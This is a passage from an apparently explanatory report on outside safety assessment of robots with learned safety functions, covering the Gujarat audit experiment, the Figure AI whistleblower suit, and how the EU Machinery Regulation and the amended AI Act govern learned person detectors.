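Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a tenth of a standard deviation is about 20 milligrams per litre, or two-thirds of the legal limit. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

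The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. More honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. An assessment of a robot does not have this effect if it ends with a signature in a private meeting.

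The experiment has limits as evidence about robots. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The experiment lasted two years, and they warn that auditors and checkers might eventually collude. It also tested auditors' honesty more than their skill, since Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure smoke. There is no settled way to measure whether a robot's vision model will miss a kneeling worker.

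### The Figure AI lawsuit

A company's own safety staff may find a hazard but fail to get the company to act on it. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, says this happened to him. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure rejected several of his safety proposals because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly, and fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports his claim that he had warned them the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

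Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the case in court, according to The Rundown Robotics. Investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before he sued (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). No court appears to have published a ruling on the claims by early December 2026, so they remain allegations.

If Gruendel is right, Figure's own expert found the hazard and the company did not want to hear about it. An outside assessor who interviewed him might have learned of it. If Figure is right, the dispute is about one employee's work and is weak evidence about safety assessment. Either way, an outside laboratory could measure how hard the robot hits and publish the result, so that people could judge whether it can fracture a skull without relying on the outcome of an employment case.

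### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection to outside assessment is that assessors have a reason to be lenient when the maker chooses and pays them. To avoid this, robot makers could, for example, pay into a fund, and an accreditation body could assign assessors by lot. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence for this approach, though it comes from another field and tested random assignment and central payment only together with repeat measurements.

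The Gujarat study is also evidence against milder remedies. On paper, the state already limited how many factories an audit team could take on, banned firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, recertified teams every two years and threatened to disqualify auditors who cheated. Auditors still misreported 29% of readings. Reputation may do more to keep auditors honest where a few large firms dominate the market, as in some kinds of certification. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but think recent American history suggests that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

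One reply to a second objection, that few assessors understand machine learning, is that they can find many serious mistakes without that knowledge. QinetiQ only had to read a list, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors only had to compare two quantities. Imrie and colleagues' verifiers had to recognize a hazard, the vehicle starting beside an obstacle, but they did not need to know how the network worked internally.

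The evidence supports this reply only for mistakes that show up in records or in a well-chosen test. An assessor may need real expertise to notice that a monitor for unfamiliar input was tuned on the test data. Formal qualifications don't settle the matter, because Gujarat's audit teams had to include people with degrees in chemistry, biology and two kinds of engineering.

Researchers could directly measure how well assessors find faults by planting 20 known faults in a robot's software, data and safety case, giving copies to ten assessment companies, and counting how many faults each one found. This would cost little compared with the size of the assessment market, and buyers would learn far more from the results than from a certificate of accreditation. I know of no reason it would be technically hard.

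Others object that the assessor sees only the file the maker has prepared. This objection is stronger when somebody invents the data. In Gujarat, a false emissions reading from a factory looked like a true one until a second team measured the same chimney. In the Nimrod and PIP cases, though, the file contained enough to reveal the problems, and the assessors didn't use it properly.

Assessors should take some measurements themselves, without warning, and the evidence for this is good. PIP's staff hid the gel only when they expected visitors, and repeat measurements exposed the false reports in Gujarat. For the warehouse robot, the assessor could borrow one from a customer, so that the maker cannot prepare it, and repeat a fifth of the stopping tests. If the maker reported 500 stops, the assessor would repeat 100, which would take perhaps two days.

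The evidence on cost and delay is less clear. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds for the Nimrod safety case, which took four years but left the fatal hazard unassessed.

No comparable figures exist for robots, so whether an assessment is worth its cost depends on how likely the assessor is to find a flaw the maker missed. Suppose an assessment of the box-picking robot costs $200,000. If it reveals that hard braking makes drops ten times as likely, and the maker fixes the problem, the fleet of 1,000 robots will have 450 fewer drops near workers each year, at a cost of about $440 per drop avoided in the first year. If the assessor has only a one in ten chance of finding the flaw, the expected cost rises to $4,400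 per drop, and the money may be better spent on stronger grippers.

Assessment delays are worst for a learned model that the maker retrains every month, because the assessment may finish after customers have switched to a newer version. The maker can reduce the problem by having the conventional safety layer, which rarely changes, assessed thoroughly, but none of the cases above tests that approach.

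Finally, makers worry about confidentiality. An assessor who examines the warehouse robot's training data may work for a competitor next month. The usual reply is that contracts can forbid disclosure and assessors can inspect sensitive material on the maker's premises. The cases offer little evidence about leaks, but they suggest that makers can open their files to outsiders. PIP, for example, gave TÜV Rheinland its design dossier, batch records and manufacturing instructions.

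Secrecy after the assessment may do more harm, because nobody else can check the assessor's work. Prescrire, a French medical journal, hopes courts will favour disclosing the clinical data that device makers and notified bodies hold. Makers could offer less than full publication. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator, and the most polluting factories still cut their pollution. The warehouse robot's maker could keep its training data private but send the whole assessment report, including the unresolved findings, to the workplace safety authority and every customer.

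## When the law requires an outside assessor

A robot maker can usually decide for itself whether to pay for an outside assessment. The main exception is in the European Union, whose machinery regulation will require makers of certain products to use a notified body from 20 January 2027. The requirement covers some learned safety functions, but manufacturers, trade unions and testing companies disagree about which ones.

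### Part A, Part B and everything else

Annex I to the European Union's regulation lists, in two parts, the products that need more than the ordinary procedure. The maker of a Part A product must always use a notified body. Part A has six items, including vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated nail guns and learned safety functions. Part B has 19, including circular saws, chainsaws and metal presses. The maker of a Part B product may assess it without a notified body, but only by following harmonised standards that are specific to that kind of product and cover every relevant legal requirement. Otherwise, the maker needs a notified body. Makers assess products on neither list themselves.

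Robots as a category are on neither list, so the maker of the box-picking robot can assess its wheels, arm and gripper without an outside assessor. The maker still has to compile technical documentation and keep it for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. An authority can also demand the source code if it needs the code to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. That definition fits a scanner's control program much better than the millions of numbers inside a trained model.

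The laser scanner that triggers the robot's protective stop is on the Part B list, under "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". The safety controller is also on that list. The scanner's supplier can assess it without an outside assessor if the standards cover all the relevant requirements.

Items 5 and 6 of Part A cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Item 5 covers safety components sold separately, and item 6 covers systems that a maker builds into its own machine. If the scanner's supplier replaced the rule-based electronics with a model that counts as self-evolving, the device would move from Part B to Part A. The supplier would then need a notified body, regardless of how many standards it followed.

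Under item 6, the notified body examines only the self-evolving system. On the box-picking robot, it would examine the person detector but not the learned model that grips boxes. The maker would still assess its own claim that the robot drops fewer than one box in 100,000, although a 20-kilogram box falling from a shelf can kill somebody.

A robot maker can also buy a detector that a notified body has already examined. According to the regulation's preamble, building such a component into a machine should not by itself require another outside assessment.

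### Why learned safety functions are in Part A

The European Commission can add products to Annex I, remove them, or move them from one part to the other. It first judges how serious a product's inherent risk is, using much the same factors as a designer choosing a performance level, and also considers how many people the product could harm. Under Article 6(7), a product with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part B unless at least one of these conditions puts it in Part A:

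- No harmonised standards, or too few, cover the relevant requirements.
- Similar serious or fatal accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the maker's precautions.
- Makers keep misapplying the standards, and enforcement has not solved the problem.
- The methods for assessing the risk are uncertain because the product or technology is new.

Legislators put items 5 and 6 in Part A when they passed the regulation in 2023, so the Commission did not have to apply these tests, but the tests still explain the choice. Learned safety functions lack harmonised standards, and engineers have no settled way to assess the risk of a detector that misses people. These functions are still rare, so nobody could point to a pattern of accidents or misapplied standards. According to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the representative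 of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC said in April 2025 that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems and that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

The legislators' reasons, given in the preamble, are that self-evolving systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, all of which might make harm more likely and more severe.

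If Article 6(7) explains why learned detectors are in Part A, the Commission would have grounds to move them to Part B once CEN had published a sound standard for learned person detectors, the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal, and engineers had agreed on how to measure miss rates. The Commission asked for machinery standards on AI safety features in January 2025, and the request remains valid until 2034.

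### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps adjusting its own parameters while it works in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but very few detectors do that. Makers normally train a model, freeze it and install the same copy in every robot. People disagree about whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving.

Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the risk comes from how machine learning works, whether or not the learning continues after sale. On this reading, item 5 or 6 would cover any safety function that relies on a trained neural network. Intertek sells assessments and would gain customers from it, but the preamble gives the argument some support. A frozen detector is just as opaque and dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. The preamble also exempts only software that is "incapable of learning or evolving"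 and programmed just for certain automated functions, and nobody programmed the detector in that sense to recognise a kneeling worker.

The case for the narrower reading rests on the wording. If every trained model were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches". *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats the two as separate properties that together identify the products needing certification. Elsewhere the regulation requires makers to consider hazards that might arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which seems to mean change after sale. A frozen model also cannot learn in the ordinary sense.

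Although the narrow reading fits the words better, the broad reading is closer to the legislators' reasons, because a frozen detector repeats its mistakes and outside scrutiny is valuable for finding hidden faults of that kind. Monthly retraining makes the question harder, because the model in the robot never changes itself but the maker replaces it every month with one trained on newer data. Somebody could argue that this makes the robot's behaviour "partially" self-evolving.

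Manufacturers have complained about the uncertainty. Four European associations, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment, asked the Commission to postpone items 5 and 6, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. They wanted the postponement to last at least 24 months after the Commission settled the interpretation in its official guide to the regulation. The relevant chapter was still unfinished in November 2026, so the delay would have lasted until at least late 2028.

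The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. It considers Annex I clear enough already, and warned that nobody knew when the guide would be ready. But its paraphrase of the rule shows why others want clarification. It says the rule covers machines that use AI as part of a safety function, which is broader than the regulation's wording because it omits "self-evolving".

By March 2026 the associations had dropped their request about AI and were asking only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules. They gave no reason, but IBF Solutions suggests that they may have wanted to improve their chances of getting that delay.

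### Waiting for the Commission's guide

The guide will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. But makers, notified bodies and national inspectors will consult the guide, so its chapter on AI safety functions will matter a great deal in practice.

A subgroup of 41 experts is drafting that chapter. In November 2025, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) expected three drafting teams to deliver texts by 12 January 2026. By April, the subgroup's leader had written a single "base" proposal for everyone to comment on because the experts held a "wide variety of positions" (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026).

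On 5 November 2026, the Commission's machinery experts approved four chapters covering cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines, but not the AI chapter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft in October.

One safety component listed in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which concern the EU's AI Act, is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The example doesn't distinguish frozen models from models that keep learning, but this doesn't settle the dispute. The guidelines treat safety components from Part A and Part B of the machinery list alike, so a frozen detector could belong to either part.

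### What depends on the answer

For a detector that a supplier sells separately, the dispute currently makes little difference, because the supplier needs a notified body on either reading. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector belongs in Part B with other devices that detect people. Its supplier could assess it without a notified body only if harmonised standards covered every relevant requirement, and none yet covers learned detection.

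The answer could decide whether any outsider assesses a detector that a robot's maker builds into its own robot. The regulation defines a safety component as something that its maker places on the market independently, and a built-in detector is not sold separately. On the narrow reading, a frozen built-in detector would apparently be on neither list, and the robot's maker could assess it alone. The same model could thus need an outside assessment if a supplier sold it to the robot's maker, but not if the maker trained it in-house.

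| Detector | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional scanner, sold separately | Part B | The supplier, if harmonised standards cover everything; otherwise a notified body |
| Model that keeps learning, sold separately | Part A, item 5 | A notified body |
| Model that keeps learning, built in by the robot's maker | Part A, item 6 | A notified body |
| Frozen model, sold separately | Disputed: Part A or Part B | A notified body, until a harmonised standard covers learned detection |
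| Frozen model, built in by the robot's maker | Disputed: Part A or neither list | A notified body on the broad reading, the maker on the narrow one |

The learned model that chooses how to grip boxes isn't in the table, because it doesn't perform a safety function. A maker that keeps the learned model out of the protective stop therefore avoids the dispute.

Even the supplier of a conventional scanner may need a notified body at first. An industry representative asked the European Commission in 2025 whether Part B products would be exempt if the standards were late, and the Commission replied that no exemption was legally possible. The regulation adds cybersecurity requirements that older standards do not cover. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, experts had nearly finished comparing about 670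 existing standards with the new law. The Commission planned to cite these standards again, with restrictions wherever they fell short, for instance on AI. A restriction on a scanner standard could mean that the scanner's supplier has to use a notified body.

### EU type-examination

A maker that needs a notified body can choose among three procedures. In EU type-examination, the notified body approves a design, and the maker then ensures that every robot it builds matches that design. In full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the maker's system for designing, building and testing its products. In unit verification, the notified body examines each machine individually, which suits a single custom-built robot better than a fleet of 1,000.

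Under the type-examination procedure in Annex VII, the maker submits the technical documentation, including the risk assessment, and at least one specimen of the product. The notified body checks whether the documents support the design, and examines and tests the specimen. For a learned detector, the documents should describe how the maker collected and labelled the training data, because examining and testing the specimen alone gives little evidence of which workers the detector will miss.

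The notified body then writes a report, and the certificate is valid for at most five years. The notified body may release the report's contents only if the maker agrees, except for what it must disclose to the authorities that supervise it. A warehouse operator who wants to know how many kneeling people the notified body included in its tests has to ask the maker for the report, and the maker can refuse. The operator can make disclosure a condition of the purchase, which may work for a large customer but probably not for a small one.

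After approval, the maker controls production without the notified body, so the procedure includes no routine unannounced factory visits. Visits of that kind would have exposed the unapproved gel in PIP's breast implants. A maker that switched to a cheaper camera two years after approval would have to report the change, but the notified body would not be visiting the production line.

The CE marking on the product must include the notified body's identification number. If a maker advertises learned person detection but the robot's CE marking has no such number, the maker has probably decided that its detector is not self-evolving. A buyer can ask the maker to explain that decision in writing.

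Certificates issued under the old law before January 2027 stay valid until they expire, but they do not prove that a product meets requirements that the new law added. The European Commission expects makers to fill this gap with a supplementary certificate, for which the notified body can examine AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

### Approving a retrained model

The maker must tell the notified body about any change to an approved design that may affect whether it still meets the legal requirements. Such a change needs a further approval, which the notified body adds to the original certificate.

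Because the wording is "may affect", expecting a retrained detector to perform better does not excuse the maker from reporting it. Retraining can also make a detector worse at recognising some people. A maker that retrains every month would produce 60 versions over the life of a five-year certificate. If each approval took ten weeks and the notified body handled them one at a time, customers would get about five new versions a year.

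The maker could reduce the delay by freezing the detector for a year while it keeps retraining the picking model, which needs no certificate. It could also collect new data all year and submit one improved detector instead of 12. Either choice leaves known mistakes in service for longer. If a robot misses a worker in a grey jacket in February and the next approved version comes out in December, the maker has to manage the problem until then, for example by slowing the robots down.

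Full quality assurance may suit frequent retraining better, because the maker can apply an approved procedure to each new version. But it has the same weakness as a process audit of a safety case, so the notified body would have to check that the procedure catches bad models, for example by asking to see a version the maker rejected.

The European Union says in the preamble that the risk assessment should cover software updates the maker foresees when the product goes on sale. A maker could specify in advance that a new version must detect people in all 60 combinations of posture, lighting and clothing at least as well as the old one. This would give the notified body a clear test for the new version, but would not replace its approval.

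### When a customer becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 18, a company that carries out a "substantial modification" of a robot takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations for the modified machine, including a new conformity assessment. An individual who modifies a machine for private use is exempt.

A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also call for either additional guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

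If a warehouse operator fits a robot with a longer arm to reach a higher shelf, the robot could tip over, so the operator adds a counterweight. The operator then legally becomes the manufacturer of that robot, because the original manufacturer did not plan the change and it created a risk that required a measure to keep the robot stable. Replacing a worn wheel with an identical one is maintenance and has no legal effect.

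Retraining fits the definition of a substantial modification less well. If the manufacturer releases monthly updates that it planned from the start, none of them is a substantial modification, though each may still need the notified body's approval. If the operator retrains the detector on its own pictures without the manufacturer's knowledge and it starts missing kneeling workers, the robot has plainly become much more dangerous. But the obvious remedy is to restore the old model, which requires no new guard or added mechanical strength, so the definition, read literally, might not apply.

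The rule is stricter for importers and distributors. Article 17 treats them as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the modified product needs no new protection. A distributor that retrained the same detector before delivering the robot would very probably be responsible for the robot as its manufacturer.

The official guide could clarify how these rules apply to software. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings, and the chapters approved in November did not include that topic.

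### Finding a notified body

The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since January 2024, three years before makers need those bodies. Each designation covers particular products, so a body that has certified presses for decades may not be designated to examine a learned detector. The warehouse robot's maker can therefore use only the bodies designated for items 5 and 6, not every body designated for machinery. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists each body's designations, and the maker should check it before promising customers a delivery date.

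The missing standards do not prevent the designation of notified bodies. According to ETUC, the Commission's expert group was told how accreditation bodies evaluate candidates in the meantime. They check that a candidate's procedures reflect the current state of the art and that its staff are competent. They also have it demonstrate its methods on test models, and gather information from the makers of machines that use AI. This is a reasonable temporary substitute, but two notified bodies could meet all these conditions and still disagree about how many kneeling workers a test needs.

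Notified bodies coordinate to limit such differences, and by April 2025 they had set up a working group on AI safety features. At the same expert group meeting, Ireland asked whether a maker would need separate notified bodies for machinery and for AI, and the Commission had no definitive answer. The worry has since eased because the European Union took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements in July 2026.

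Demand for outside assessment may be low at first. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, and the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) includes the British government's view that relatively few machines currently use AI in ways that would count as high-risk. If demand is low, manufacturers would have short waits, but few notified bodies would have much experience of learned detectors.

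### No general approval in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the notified body. The maker of the warehouse robot can sell it in Ohio without showing it to an authority or an outside assessor, whether its detector is conventional, frozen or still learning.

Much of the legal responsibility falls on the employer. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the warehouse operator must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty, along with specific rules such as one on guarding dangerous machine parts. It can inspect the warehouse and fine the operator, but its inspectors often arrive only after an accident or a complaint. Inspectors can use an industry standard such as R15.06 to help show that a hazard was recognised.

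OSHA requires outside certification for some workplace equipment, particularly electrical equipment. Private companies that OSHA recognises, called Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories, test products against published safety standards and authorise makers to use their marks. Much of this testing concerns electric shock and fire. A laboratory's mark on the robot's charger is good evidence that the charger is safe, but it doesn't show whether the robot will stop for a kneeling worker.

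A few fields are stricter, such as surgical robotics, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews robots before they go on sale. For warehouse robots, the pressure to show that they are safe comes mostly from customers, insurers and the threat of a lawsuit, and a start-up selling to small warehouses may never have a customer who asks for evidence.

### Automated driving

International rules on automated driving require outsiders to examine much more than a single safety function. In 2020, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 157, its first rules for a system that takes over the driving. The regulation covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. In countries that apply it, the maker needs approval before sale. The maker has to explain its safety concept to the approval authority, submit the system to tests and show that it manages safety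 properly throughout the system's life.

The forum has since drafted broader rules for automated driving systems. The maker would have to present a safety case for the whole system and undergo an audit of its safety management. The drafts come in two versions because some countries, including the United States, let carmakers certify their own vehicles, while others require approval by an authority.

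A similar rule for the box-picking robot would have an assessor review the maker's claim about dropped boxes as well as the detector. The assessor could ask why all 300,000 test picks took place in an empty aisle. Under item 6 of the EU's list, the notified body has no duty to ask this, because the gripping model is not a safety function.

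## How stricter domain requirements override a generic assurance profile

EU machinery law does not require outside assessment of the warehouse robot's gripping model, but the maker may still hold a certificate, issued under a generic assurance profile, that appears to cover it. When such a profile and a robot standard cover the same hazard, the maker has to know which one takes precedence, and for how much of the hazard.

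### Three generic profiles

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify it.

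The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary and does not lead to certification. It groups its recommended activities under four headings: govern (assigning responsibility for AI risks), map (describing the setting in which people will use the system), measure (measuring how well the system performs) and manage (deciding what to do about the risks). NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept.

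Most of the EU AI Act's legal requirements for products apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data for training and testing, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and give users adequate instructions. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. The provider must also have a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, lists the risks that these duties address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack.

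### Why a generic profile does not show that a stop reaches PL d

PL d requires a safety function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. None of the three profiles contains a figure of that kind.

Suppose the maker sells two versions of the robot under one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In the cheaper version, the protective stop is a single chain without self-tests and reaches only PL b. In the other, self-tests bring it to PL d. The company's AI policy and audits are the same for both. Even an excellent auditor could miss the difference, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI, and the scanner, controller and brakes contain no AI.

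A maker could follow the NIST framework carefully, find that its learned detector misses one person in 10,000, compare that with a human driver, and decide that the risk was acceptable. At ten encounters an hour, however, that miss rate is 1,000 times the limit for PL d. The AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy leaves the same decision to the maker until a standard or a notified body sets a number.

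A PL d rating is equally poor evidence on subjects the generic profiles do cover. It doesn't show that the training images included people in wheelchairs, or that the company considered how workers feel about being filmed all day. The maker therefore has to compare the documents one requirement at a time.

### Precedence among machinery standards

Under ISO 12100, if a type C standard, which covers one kind of machine, deviates from a technical provision in a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence. Type B standards such as ISO 13849-1 apply this rule only to machines designed and built according to the type C standard. A maker therefore can't use one figure from a type C standard such as ISO 10218 and ignore the rest.

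A stricter domain requirement overrides only the corresponding generic provision. ISO 10218-2 sets PL d for the protective stop, so the maker doesn't need the risk method in ISO 13849-1 to choose a level. The maker still needs ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 to calculate whether a particular combination of scanner, controller and brakes reaches PL d.

IEC 61508 has no sentence giving sector standards precedence over it. IEC wrote it partly to help committees draft standards for particular sectors, and engineers generally infer that a sector standard comes first. However, sector standards often refer back to IEC 61508, as IEC 62061 does for complex programmable electronics.

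Robot standards contain very little on machine learning, so they override few of the general requirements for it. If a maker uses a learned detector in the protective stop, ISO 10218-2 sets the safety level that the stop must reach, but the maker has to turn to IEC 61508 and the unfinished TS 22440 for how to reach it.

### Articles 9 and 2 of the Machinery Regulation

EU law has its own precedence rule in Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation. If more specific EU harmonisation legislation wholly or partly covers a machine's risks, the regulation does not apply to that machine "to the extent that that specific Union legislation covers such risks". ISO standards, national laws and customer contracts cannot trigger Article 9 because they are not EU harmonisation legislation.

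The words "to the extent" matter most in practice. If the maker sold the box-picking robot to a paint warehouse where solvent vapour could ignite, the EU's directive on equipment for explosive atmospheres would govern the risk of explosion, and the Machinery Regulation would still govern the risk of the arm hitting somebody.

EU medical-device law can add general machinery requirements to its own. A surgical robot is both a medical device and a machine, so it must also meet the machinery requirements wherever they are more specific than the medical ones. Its maker has to compare the two sets of requirements for each hazard.

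Article 2 excludes some products entirely, including road vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law. Machinery mounted on those vehicles is still covered, so if the maker bolted its arm to a van, the regulation would apply to the arm but not the van. Article 2 also excludes machines specially designed for or used in a nuclear installation, but only if their conformity with the regulation "may undermine the nuclear safety of that installation". For example, a mandatory emergency stop could leave a container of spent fuel hanging outside its shielding.

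"May undermine" is a low threshold, and no wording such as "to the extent" limits the exclusion. When it applies, the machine falls outside the whole regulation, including the requirements that protect a technician from its arm. Nuclear regulators and general workplace law can fill the gap, but Article 2 applies the exclusion whether or not they do.

Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation could not easily have settled whether that regulation or the AI Act takes precedence, because the AI Act is more specific about the technology and the Machinery Regulation is more specific about the product. Legislators dealt with the question by moving machinery from one list to another.

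### How Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. For products under a Section A law, such as medical devices and toys, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under a Section B law, only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and EU legislators have to build equivalent requirements into the product law.

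Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The articles that still apply to machinery include the test of what counts as high-risk. A new article lets member states allow real-world trials of such systems, under a plan that the maker and an authority agree on.

To replace the duties that no longer apply directly, EU law requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as data, documentation, human oversight, quality management, monitoring and incident reporting. They must also give a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

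The Commission will do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. Either institution can object within two months and can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by the beginning of April 2028, which would leave makers only four months to adapt to the final text.

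### AI Act standards in the meantime

Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, makers may use those the Commission has cited or adopted under the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to conform with the machinery requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems".

The preamble supports a narrow reading of those words, because it refers to standards that "cover the relevant essential requirements". A standard on training data would then support the maker's claims about data, but the maker would still have to show by other means that the stop reaches PL d. The words could also be read as covering everything the detector does, including how reliably it stops the robot, in which case a generic standard could be used in place of PL d.

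Makers with no standard to follow must still assess the risk. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base the assessment on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take account of the state of science and technology. For the warehouse robot, that means ISO 10218-2 for the safety level of the stop function and probably TR 5469 for the learned detector.

### What now counts as a safety component

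An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component (or itself a product under the machinery law) and the product belongs to a category that needs third-party assessment. According to the Department for the Economy, the second condition covers products whose makers can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Products on neither list in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation are outside the definition.

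Regulation 2026/1744 narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that a maker uses solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control, in ways unrelated to safety, does not qualify. But a component still qualifies, as under the old definition, if its failure would endanger people.

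The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, only the AI Act's definition of "safety component" matters when deciding whether a system is high-risk. Machinery law limits the term to parts sold separately. A detector that the robot's maker builds in can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under machinery law.

The gripping model is meant for automation, but if it fails, the robot can drop 20 kilograms on somebody, so the model probably qualifies as a safety component. The model is not high-risk if the robot does not need assessment by a notified body. Its status is less clear if the robot needs that assessment because it also has a detector that keeps learning. The notified body examines only the detector, but the robot as a whole could count as a product that needs outside assessment.

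The second condition also depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving". On the narrow reading, a frozen detector that the maker builds into its own robot is on neither list, so it is not high-risk and the 2028 requirements would not apply to it. A maker could therefore avoid both the notified body and the AI requirements by freezing its model after training and building it into its own robots.

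### The argument over the move

Supporters of the move wanted to avoid duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French occupational risk body, explains that a maker should no longer have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then assess the complete machine under machinery law. The German machinery association VDMA had complained of "double regulation", according to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), by a digital industry association, puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year.

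That figure is an upper limit from a lobby group, and a company saves the money only if its machine would have counted as high-risk. The British government expects few machines to meet that test at present, which suggests that a typical small machine builder would have saved nothing.

The union federation industriAll Europe argued in a letter to the European Parliament that the AI Act already let makers cover its requirements in the assessment their sector's law demands. It has a point, since the European Union's preamble lists three provisions that allow this and describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". Yet the preamble also justifies moving machinery partly on the grounds that the two laws might overlap. Even with a single assessment, a maker would have had to keep up with changes to two laws and two sets of standards, which is a real expense for a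 small company.

The main objection is that workers lose protection. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, officials of the trade union confederation ETUC imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but because the truck kept no record, nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The officials describe a "two-year limbo" until August 2028, and argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

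The forklift's maker would face the current gap in high-risk duties under the AI Act even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because the regulation that moved it also postponed those duties for AI in every kind of regulated product, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The move matters more once the duties start. On that date, a medical device will come under them automatically, but a forklift will come under equivalent duties only if the Commission has finished its work. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on standards being ready.

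The officials also overstate the gap when they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Annex III already requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions, and makers must keep the data for a year. These records would help with the forklift only if its model counts as self-evolving, and they are for the authorities, not the driver. The unions have a stronger case on training data. Annex III has nothing comparable to the AI Act's quality criteria for data sets, and the forklift could have failed because its training data included too few pictures of people stepping out from behind boxes.

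The worry about the definition of a safety component seems less serious. An AI emergency brake is meant to prevent collisions, so it easily meets the new definition. The bigger risk is that the forklift is on neither list because its model is frozen.

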